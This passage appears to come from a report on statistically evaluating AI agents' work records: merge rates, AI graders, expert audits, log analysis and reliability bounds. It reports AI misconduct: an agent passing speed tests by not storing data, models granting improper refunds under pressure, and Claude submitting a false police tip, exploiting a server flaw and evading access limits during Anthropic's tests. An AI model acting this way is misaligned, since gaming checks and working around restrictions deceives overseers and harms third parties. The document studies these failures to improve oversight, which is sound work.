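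How long code lasts isn't a reliable grade either. Vaughan (2026), in *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal*, cites Pham and Ghaleb's finding that named elements of agents' code, such as functions, lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for people's. But Rahman and Shihab, whom Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code. Code may survive because it works or because nobody uses it. It may also disappear quickly because users give agents more experimental work, as Vaughan suggests.

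For performance improvements, researchers can check directly whether the merged code does what the agent claimed. In the Cal.com example, Devin reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds, and nobody reported repeating the measurement before the merge. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged improvements from various projects. Of these, 18 achieved the claimed gain, three achieved less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 14 of the 30, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs that the tests didn't cover.

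They also reran 23 rejected improvements and reproduced the claimed gain in only six. The two success rates aren't comparable because they used a different method and a looser standard for the rejected changes, but the six cases show that projects also turn down changes that work.

### Why recent work looks better than it is

Because defects take time to appear, an agent's newest work always looks better than its older work. Suppose a project merges 100 of an agent's changes on the first day of April, May and June. In every batch, developers will discover two defective changes in the first month, three in the second and five in the third. On June 30, the record looks like this:

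| Merged on | Time since merge | Defective changes found so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1 | 3 months | 10 of 100 |
| May 1 | 2 months | 5 of 100 |
| June 1 | 1 month | 2 of 100 |

The agent's defect rate seems to have fallen from 10% to 2%, although the agent has not changed. Pooling the batches gives 17 of 300, or 5.7%, which is also too low.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients have joined a study only recently, avoids this error. The most common version is the Kaplan–Meier method. It calculates the chance of getting through each month using only the changes that researchers have observed for that long, then multiplies the results:

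- All 300 changes have been in use for a month, and 294 had no known defect at the end of it: 294/300 = 0.980.
- Of the April and May changes, 196 entered their second month without a known defect, and 190 finished it without one: 190/196 ≈ 0.969.
- Of the April changes, 95 entered their third month and 90 finished it: 90/95 ≈ 0.947.

The product is 0.90, so the estimated defect rate after three months is 10%, which is correct. But this assumes that newer changes will fail at the same rate as older ones did at the same age. The third-month figure comes entirely from April, so it may not apply to the current agent if the vendor replaced the model in May.

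A simpler solution is to drop work that is too recent. For their main figures, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues excluded everything merged in the last 30 days of the data, which removed 67 of the 130 Claude Code pull requests. They used the Kaplan–Meier method to keep recent merges in their comparison of agents and people, which gave a 30-day repair rate of 4.5% for agents and 2.6% for people.

Merge rates have the same problem. Russo points out that the last recorded decision in AIDev's popular subset came less than four hours after the last pull request opened, so projects had little time to accept the newest ones. He collected the human pull requests for his comparison in June 2026, which gave projects eleven more months to decide on them. To make the comparison fair, he ignored any decision made after AIDev's data ended.

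### What acceptance says about the agent and the reviewers

A merged pull request is good evidence for an existence claim, because anyone can inspect the code and see that the project accepted it. A merge rate can also support a rate claim, provided that the claim is about acceptance and specifies the projects, the kinds of task, and whether users had already thrown away some of the work. The merge rate doesn't measure the share of work that was correct. Two agents' merge rates are comparable only if the same projects give them similar tasks, apply the same screening, and have the same people decide.

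Acceptance data can reveal more about the reviewers than about the agent. Suppose the firm divides the invoice agent's entries at random between two clerks, and one approves 99% of them while the other approves 92%. With enough invoices, both clerks see work of about the same quality, so the seven-point gap comes from the clerks. The first may be missing errors, or the second may be rejecting correct entries. To find out which, the firm needs someone to grade a sample of the entries against the original invoices.

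## Grading thousands of outputs with experts and models

Vermont needed more than 160 teachers to grade fewer than 7,000 portfolios. The invoice agent produces 7,000 entries in about four months, and a vendor whose agent does the same work for 100 clients gets that many in less than two days. No panel of accountants can read them all, so a program or another AI model has to do most of the grading. These automated graders make mistakes too, so someone has to measure how often they are wrong.

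### Experts, automatic checks and AI models

An expert usually grades with a rubric, a written list of what makes an output good. The accountant's rubric might cover the supplier, the amount, the tax code and the purchase order. An expert can also judge things that are hard to define, such as whether the agent should have phoned a supplier whose bank details had changed, and may notice problems the rubric doesn't mention. But experts are slow, and they disagree, as Vermont's teachers did even after training together.

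A program can compare the amount entered with the amount on the purchase order thousands of times for almost nothing. It always grades the same entry the same way, so it also repeats its mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. On HCAST, a benchmark of software tasks, a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of research papers, the scoring program accepted too narrow a range of numbers and underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

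Programs also pass bad work. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. Even working code may not be good enough to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that maintainers would refuse to merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass. Many of those solutions were hard to read or ignored the project's conventions.

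An AI model can apply a rubric to text that a simple program can't judge, and it works much faster than an expert. Kirgis and colleagues compared two AI graders with people on the difficult job of finding the faulty tasks among the 50 in τ-bench's airline test. Their own manual check found 25. Both models missed very few of these but raised many false alarms. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 and flagged 12 others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9 others. A team at Amazon that had checked the same tasks separately found 20 of the 25 and flagged 4 others.

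Overall, Claude agreed with the manual check on 40 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 on 36 and the Amazon team on 41. Claude therefore matched one group of experts about as often as another group of experts did. However, Kirgis and colleagues made their manual check after an AI model had labeled the tasks, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the models'.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared scores from two trained teachers and seven AI models on 120 pieces of writing by students of Chinese. The teachers' scores were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. The newest models in the study date from around the end of 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

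### Why more outputs don't fix grading errors

With thousands of grades, it is natural to expect the errors to average out. Some do, but not those that come from the grader's own leanings. In Vermont's grade 4 mathematics, those leanings limited the reliability of a single grader's scores to about 0.68, however many pieces a portfolio contained. Adding graders raises the limit:

highest possible reliability = S / (S + (G + SG)/*r*)

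S is the variance from differences between students, G is the variance from graders' leniency, SG is the variance from graders' leanings toward particular students, and *r* is the number of graders who mark every piece. With the 1993 figures, the result for two graders is 15 / (15 + 3.5), or about 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take five graders, even if every student handed in an infinite number of pieces.

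An AI grader is like a single Vermont teacher, because one model with one set of instructions grades everything. Running 1,000 copies of it speeds up the grading but doesn't add a second opinion.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured this limit for AI graders. Nine models graded answers from 42 AI systems (14 models with three prompts each) on a scale from 0 to 5. Each grader scored every answer three times. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand chose because its questions separated strong systems from weak ones. Anand's formula leaves out leniency, because a harsh grader lowers every system's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. With leniency left out, Vermont's limit for one grader would be 0.75.

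Six of the nine graders were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate, from another provider, of one of the six. The table shows the highest reliability one grader could reach with unlimited questions, and how many graders it would take to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions.

| Questions | Limit for one grader (six current models) | Graders needed for 0.80 | Limit for one grader (all nine) | Graders needed for 0.80 |
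| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anand's selected set | 0.93 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |

Good current models did fairly well on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench, the unrounded limit was 0.798, so a single grader could never reach 0.80. These figures also make the graders look better than they would when comparing similar systems, because the 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to much stronger ones. When Anand compared only ten current leading models, differences between systems made up 2% to 4% of the variance on three of the four sets. A firm choosing between two good agents faces this harder comparison.

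Better instructions raised the limit on MT-Bench from 0.62 to 0.80 and reduced the number of graders needed from 18 to 3. Anand replaced the general rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and give the grader reference answers for some questions. For the invoice agent, this suggests giving the AI grader the purchase order and the firm's tax rules instead of just asking whether an entry looks right.

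Asking which of two answers was better worked best, with a limit of 0.986, although this part of the study covered only 12 systems and 24 questions. It introduced a different error, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. An evaluator can balance this out by showing each pair in both orders. But comparing pairs can only show which agent is better, not how often it fails, since the better of two invoice entries may still be wrong.

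Adding graders helps less if they are similar. In a separate test with open-weight models, Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so three models from one vendor don't provide three independent grades. Anand also requested repeated grades, but the software that passed on the requests returned a saved copy of the first grade 99.8% of the time. If Anand hadn't noticed this, the graders would have appeared perfectly consistent.

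In one test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI graders judged whether 141 answers from four AI models were safe. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. Graders' disagreements about particular answers and their different reactions to the wording of the instructions brought the total to 73%. The usual standard error ignores these sources of variance, and it was 53% to 70% too small in this test and another on political labels.

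The problem gets worse as the record grows. Suppose an AI grader passes 92% of 10,000 outputs. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.5% to 92.5%. If the grader is lenient and experts would pass only 84%, the whole interval is too high. With 100 outputs, the interval would be about ten times as wide and would come much closer to including 84%. In Messing's analysis of votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare AI models' answers, the usual intervals also contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

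Messing estimated that using three graders and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error of the safety rate by 49%, at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the original cost, would cut it by only another 5%. At the original cost, the best design would use fewer answers and more graders, and would cut the error by 9%. But all three graders could be too lenient in the same way, and comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it. Messing notes that an evaluator needs answers whose correct grades are already known to detect this.

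### Correcting a model's grades with an expert audit

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap grades from an AI model with a few from experts. The model grades every output, and experts grade a random sample to measure the model's average error. The evaluator then subtracts that error from the overall result.

Suppose the model grades 10,000 outputs and passes 92% of them. Experts then grade a random 400, without seeing the model's verdicts, and get these results:

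| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model passes | 328 | 40 | 368 |
| Model fails | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 336 | 64 | 400 |

The model wrongly passed 40 outputs and wrongly failed 8, so it overstated the number of good outputs by 32 in 400, or 8 points. The corrected pass rate is:

92% − (40 − 8)/400 = 92% − 8% = 84%

The margin of error depends mainly on how much the model's error varies from one output to the next. Each wrong pass counts as 1, each wrong fail as −1 and each correct grade as 0. The variance of these numbers is 48/400 − 0.08², or 0.1136, so the standard error is √(0.1136/400), or about 1.7 points. The 95% margin is about 3.3 points either way.

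The experts passed 336 of the 400 outputs they graded, so their grades alone would also have given 84%. The margin of error would have been 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/400), or about 3.6 points. To reduce it to 3.3 points, they would have had to grade about 470 outputs. The model's 10,000 grades therefore saved them from grading about 70 more, or roughly six hours' work at five minutes an invoice.

A more accurate model would save much more grading. If it had disagreed with the experts on only 8 of the 400 outputs, wrongly passing six and wrongly failing two, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. Experts working alone would need to grade about 2,700 outputs to match that. The saving also matters more when each output takes longer to grade. If a legal contract takes an expert an hour, grading even 70 fewer would save nearly two weeks of work.

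If the model grades badly enough, the correction adds more noise than the extra grades remove, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the model. A refined version of the method avoids this by weighting the model's grades according to how well they agree with the experts' grades. In the first example, this would reduce the margin slightly further, to about 3.2 points.

The correction fixes the average but not the individual grades. In the first example, the model agreed with the experts on 88% of the outputs but caught only 24 of the 64 bad ones. Of all 10,000 outputs, it passed 9,200, and about 1,000 of those would be wrong. The firm can trust the corrected rate of 84%, but it can't pay an invoice just because the model passed it.

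A correction also doesn't carry over to other work. If foreign invoices make up 5% of the sample, the experts have graded only 20 of them, and a separate rate for those invoices would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The firm also needs a separate audit for each agent it compares. Anand's limit exists because a grader may favor one system over another, and a correction measured on one agent's work would not remove that bias from the other agent's grades.

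Finally, the method treats the experts' grades as correct. If the accountants' leniency makes their pass rate three points too high, the corrected rate will also be three points too high. Having two accountants independently grade part of the sample would show how much they disagree, but not whether they make the same mistakes.

### What the output doesn't show

Even perfect grades on outputs can give a false picture of the agent. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave at a conference. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the new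 version calculated each one when it was requested.

Krentsel, Stoica and their colleagues trace this to two omissions. Nobody had written down that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The test also used predictable values, which real users wouldn't. Fixing one omission wouldn't have fixed the other. They also argue that adding more AI reviewers is not enough if the reviewers work from the same requirements and tests, because they may overlook the same things.

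A reviewer told to look for loopholes may do better. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* takes its database example from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes a custom database for each job. The system includes an auditor that attacks each design and adds new tests. Its databases passed all the tests for 18 jobs and were faster than the best standard product on every one. Claude Code alone either exploited the tests or produced slower databases. The system also had other additions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the auditor.

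Someone who read the new code, or the log of how the agent wrote it, could have seen that the code never saved anything. Likewise, if the invoice agent copies last month's rent instead of reading the new bill, a grader can detect this only from the log until the rent goes up.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should always analyze logs, for three reasons. A score may misrepresent what the agent can do, a correct score may not predict how useful the agent will be at work, and a successful result may hide dangerous behavior. They based their list of problems on hundreds of public logs and on reports from several evaluation groups.

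They then tested the argument on τ-bench's airline test, using results from 13 models. To find faulty tasks, they first looked for ones that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They gave AI graders the full log, the airline's policy and the answer key, then checked each task by hand. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

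Each model's score was the share of tasks it passed in all five runs. The average score was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. It nearly doubled because removing the faulty tasks cut the total by about half but removed almost none of the roughly ten tasks that the average model passed consistently.

The 40.0% may be a little too high, because the AI graders checked only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures, looking for ones that should have been successes. Tasks that let agents pass with bad work would have been harder to find. A firm would get a similarly one-sided correction if it reviewed only the complaints about its invoice agent, or only its approved entries.

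The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The ratio is rough because it comes from a few tasks and an AI grader's judgment. An airline would still want to know about the difference, because real customers will push harder once they learn that pushing works.

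People mostly use the record to decide what to let the agent do next, and an entry that was right by luck is weak evidence about how the agent will handle next month's invoices. Some people object that only results matter. This objection is more persuasive for a portfolio than for a benchmark, because the work in a portfolio is real, and an invoice that the agent paid correctly by luck has still been paid.

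A more practical objection is that long logs can run to a million tokens, so an AI model has to read most of them, and it will make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specific behavior in a log is much easier than doing the original task. They recommend checking the model's verdicts against people's on logs that weren't used to write its instructions. They also say that the acceptable errors depend on the purpose. A search for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, should mainly avoid missing cases, because a person can quickly dismiss false alarms. Estimating how common a behavior is requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms.

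### Anthropic's late discoveries

Even a complete set of logs is useful only if someone reads it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was the police's site for unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as if it might have information.

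CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the police didn't know an AI model had sent the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic itself had taken more than two months to find out. After Anthropic told them, the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no one had forwarded it to them. A grader who checked only whether Claude had completed its example task might well have passed it.

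The case was part of a wider review, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. It describes four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a payment or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool

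Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. According to Fortune, Anthropic said that in most of the reported cases Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that works around restrictions on the job may have an excellent success rate, because the workarounds often succeed. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing Claude's training.

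An earlier investigation shows how hard it is to search records of this size. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 logs in July and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The scan relied on an AI agent to find the relevant logs and missed a set of them. Anthropic came across that set in August while gathering logs to share with METR, and found a fourth case in it, from January.

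Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. Reviewing them at one minute per log would have taken a person working full-time more than 75 years. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are too few to show how often it would miss one, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

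The invoice firm has far fewer logs, so it can read them sooner. A program can flag every log in which the agent paid a new account, sent a message outside the firm or tried again after it was denied access to software. A clerk can read the flagged logs the same day, in time to stop a payment. The accountant should also read a random sample of the remaining logs each month, because the program flags only problems that somebody anticipated.

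## How much a run of successes proves

Suppose the accountant grades 300 randomly chosen entries by the invoice agent, overlooks nothing, and finds no errors. The agent's failure rate may still be above zero, since an agent that fails on one invoice in 1,000 would produce a clean record of 300 about 74% of the time. But the record does rule out high failure rates.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, and the tasks are independent of each other, the chance that it gets through *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the smaller this chance. The usual convention is to reject any *p* that would make the clean record less than 5% likely, so the highest remaining failure rate satisfies:

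(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean tasks, the failure rate is below about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If the accountant finds failures, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

| Failures in 300 tasks | Observed failure rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) |
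| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 invoices, the firm would need it to process about 30,000 without a failure. That would take about 18 months at the firm's current volume, plus 2,500 hours of the accountant's time. Certifying that the agent pays a fraudulent invoice less than once in 100,000 would take 300,000 invoices, or 15 years.

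As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have at most a 5% chance of occurring. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. If every agent on the market failed on 2% of invoices, one that had processed 300 without a failure would have been lucky, and its true failure rate would still be 2%.

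As with any consecutive series, someone also has to set the starting point in advance. If a vendor restarts the count after every failure, an agent that fails 1% of the time will complete 300 clean tasks in a row after about 1,900 tasks on average.

### Certificates based on a pass rate

In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose certifying agents by their pass rate on simulated tasks. An agent that passes at least 95% is approved for use. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a manual review first, and one that scores lower is blocked.

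An agent that passes 19 of 20 tasks scores 95%, but the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. The same score could therefore come from an agent that fails one task in four.

Tuan and Sanyal leave the number of tasks to whoever runs the certification. Their own experiment used test suites of 30 tasks each, but to compare ways of writing the tasks rather than to certify an agent. With 30 tasks, an agent needs 29 passes for approval. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would be approved about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would fail to get approval about 23% of the time.

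A certifier could instead require enough evidence that the true success rate is above 95%. An agent could meet this standard by passing 59 of 59 tasks, or at least 292 of 300. But some good agents would also fail under this stricter rule. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would have slightly less than an even chance of passing at least 292 of 300 tasks, so its vendor would have to pay for a longer test.

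More tasks don't help if they all leave out the same things. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of writing test tasks for banks, insurers and hospitals. The best covered 48% of 125 regulatory requirements on average. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, and the tests caught between 40% and 57% of them, depending on how the tasks were written. An agent can pass every task in such a suite and still break a rule that no task covers. Their proposal requires 95% coverage for a valid certificate, far more than any of their suites reached.

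### Outputs that fail together

The rule of three assumes that each task is a separate test of the agent. Invoices from the same supplier aren't separate tests, because they share a layout, a currency and usually a tax code. If the agent can read one of them, it can probably read the rest.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because people in the same household or town also tend to give similar answers. If *n* outputs come in groups of *m*, and outputs in the same group have a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

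effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose the firm's 10,000 invoices come from 100 suppliers, with 100 from each, and *r* is 0.1. The effective number is 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 917. If all 10,000 are correct, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.33% instead of 0.03%.

| Correlation within groups | Effective number of outputs | Upper bound after a clean record |
| --- | --- | --- |
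| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

More invoices from the same suppliers add very little. With *r* at 0.1, a million invoices from these 100 suppliers would count as 999, compared with 917 for the first 10,000. Invoices from new suppliers would help much more.

The formula was designed for averages, so it gives only a rough bound for a record without failures. A bigger problem is that nobody can estimate *r* from such a record, because it has no failures that could cluster. The firm has to estimate *r* from the agent's earlier mistakes or from similar agents, or calculate the bound for several values of *r*.

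Copies of one agent provide less independent evidence than the same number of people. If 100 clerks each process 100 invoices without an error, they have shown that 100 people with different habits can do the job. But 100 copies of one agent have the same model, instructions and scaffold, so a fault in any of these is in every copy. If the firm gives the same 100 invoices to all 100 copies, it will get 10,000 outputs but learn little more than it would from one copy.

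Tuan and Sanyal describe a shared fault of this kind at a Vietnamese bank. They ran an agent that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, but did not let it make the decisions. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two people on the list because one misconfigured rule for converting names into Latin letters dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Every copy of the agent would have applied the same rule, and a test with only English names would not have revealed the problem.

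*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster in time. The inputs that cause failures often arrive together, as when a large supplier changes its invoice format. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more failures, as when the invoice agent saved the wrong tax code in March. Working conditions can get steadily harder, for example toward the end of a quarter.

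### Failure rates too low to test

Reliability engineers faced the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 aircraft at once would still take over 340 years.

Two 1993 papers, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing alone can't establish failure rates this low for software. Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb is that if an assessor knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, there is about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without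 failing. By that rule, 10,000 clean invoices give the firm about even odds that the next 10,000 will also be clean.

Butler and Finelli also considered getting around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together only once in a million hours. But different teams may make the same mistakes, and proving that they don't would take as much testing as proving the low failure rate directly. The same objection applies to a firm that has three AI models check each invoice and multiplies their error rates.

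Kalra and Paddock of RAND applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

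When Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020, the self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. It has driven far more since. Simulated miles are easy to accumulate, but how much they show depends on how realistic the simulation is.

Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from a trend. Test drivers take over from self-driving cars less often as the cars improve. A company can use this trend to plan its testing, but Zhao and colleagues reject it as direct evidence of safety. If the invoice agent's minor errors fall by half every month, the firm can't conclude that the agent's rate of paying fraudsters is falling as fast.

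AI agents are cheaper to test than cars or aircraft. Kapoor and colleagues paid less than two dollars per attempt for their benchmark runs, so 300,000 simulated invoices might cost around half a million dollars, which a large vendor could afford. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 10 million would cost 100 times as much. The simulation would also need realistic fraudsters, including some using tricks the test designers hadn't thought of.

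### Conservative Bayesian inference

If test results aren't enough evidence on their own, an assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine them with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it according to how well each rate predicts the results. But nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to every possible rate. With few or no failures in the record, the answer depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up.

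Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. Suppose the firm wants to claim that the invoice agent fails less than once in 1,000 invoices. Zhao and colleagues' version works like this:

1. The assessor chooses a stricter engineering goal, say one failure in 10,000, and states how confident they are that the agent already meets it, say 80%. They also state the lowest failure rate that is possible at all, say one in a million.
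2. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, because they don't specify how the 80% is spread over the rates below the goal or how the 20% is spread over the rates above it.
3. The method looks for the prior that leaves the least confidence in the claim. Zhao and colleagues prove that all its probability sits on just two failure rates. For a clean record, 80% sits exactly at the goal, one in 10,000. The other 20% sits just above one in 1,000, where the agent is barely bad enough to make the claim false and is most likely to pass the test anyway.
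4. The assessor updates this prior with the results. After 1,000 clean invoices, the better agent had a 90.5% chance of producing the record, and the worse one had a 36.8% chance. The confidence in the claim is therefore:

(0.8 × 0.905) / (0.8 × 0.905 + 0.2 × 0.368) ≈ 0.91

Any other prior that fits the assessor's statements would give at least 91%. To reach 95%, the firm would need about 1,730 clean invoices, compared with the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. (The two kinds of confidence mean different things, but people use both to make the same decisions.) How much the method saves depends on the initial confidence:

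| Initial confidence that the agent meets the goal | Clean invoices needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no test at all, and one who starts at 50% needs more invoices than the rule of three requires. The source of that initial confidence therefore matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use, and lowering the figure to allow for doubts about the data. A maker of nuclear protection systems may have such a history, but most vendors of AI agents don't, and nobody can yet verify the design of a large AI model the way engineers verify simpler software.

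A simple safety system around the agent is a more promising source of initial confidence. For example, a short program could block every payment to a bank account that a supplier changed in the past month, whatever the agent decides. Programmers can check such a program thoroughly enough to justify some confidence about fraudulent payments. Self-driving cars have similar monitors that bring the car to a safe stop. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with such monitors. The templates list specific doubts, such as gaps in the tests, that the assessor has to answer before relying on the argument.

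The method is very sensitive to failures. In the example, one failure among 1,730 invoices would cut the guaranteed confidence from 95% to about 2%. The most pessimistic prior would then be one in which the good agent fails only once in a million invoices, so a failure almost certainly came from the bad agent. The firm would need about 8,500 invoices, with no second failure, to return to 95%. But the 2% is the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs, not an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. If the assessor could rule out failure rates below one in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence would be 18%.

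### When a clean record lowers confidence

Salako and Zhao extended the method to cases where failures may come in clusters, using nuclear plants and self-driving cars as examples. They found that a system with no failures can deserve less confidence than one with a few. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because even good results will eventually lower that confidence.

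A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a vendor's invoice agent processes a million invoices every six months for 100 clients, and there are only two possibilities:

- The agent is good. It fails on one invoice in 10,000, at random.
- The agent is fragile. About twice a year something breaks, and it gets everything wrong for nearly two days, or about 10,000 invoices, until somebody fixes it. The rest of the time it makes no mistakes.

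The fragile agent fails on 1% of invoices overall, 100 times as often as the good one. But it rarely breaks, and 10,000 invoices are less than two days' work, so it has a 98% chance of getting through them without a failure. The good agent has only a 37% chance. If the vendor was 80% confident that the agent was good, a clean record of 10,000 invoices should reduce that confidence to 60%.

Now suppose the record contains just one failure, with correct entries before and after it. The good agent could easily produce this record, but the fragile one almost never would, because its failures come thousands at a time, so the vendor can be practically certain that the agent is good.

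The example leaves out a third possibility, that the agent fails often and at random. Any failure would make this possibility more likely. Salako and Zhao's method allows for many more possibilities, and they found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. But a vendor whose agent has no recorded failures should still ask how long the agent would go on failing once it started. The length of time the record covers may be more informative here than the number of invoices, because judging an agent that breaks twice a year takes several years of records.

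### Utah's acne prescriptions

Firms and regulators often give an agent more freedom in stages as its record grows. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose app can issue a first prescription for acne. Patients scan their faces, answer questions about their health and receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

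ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. The last column of the table applies the rule of three.

| Patients | Review by physicians | Upper bound if they find no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
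| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | Depends on the number sampled |

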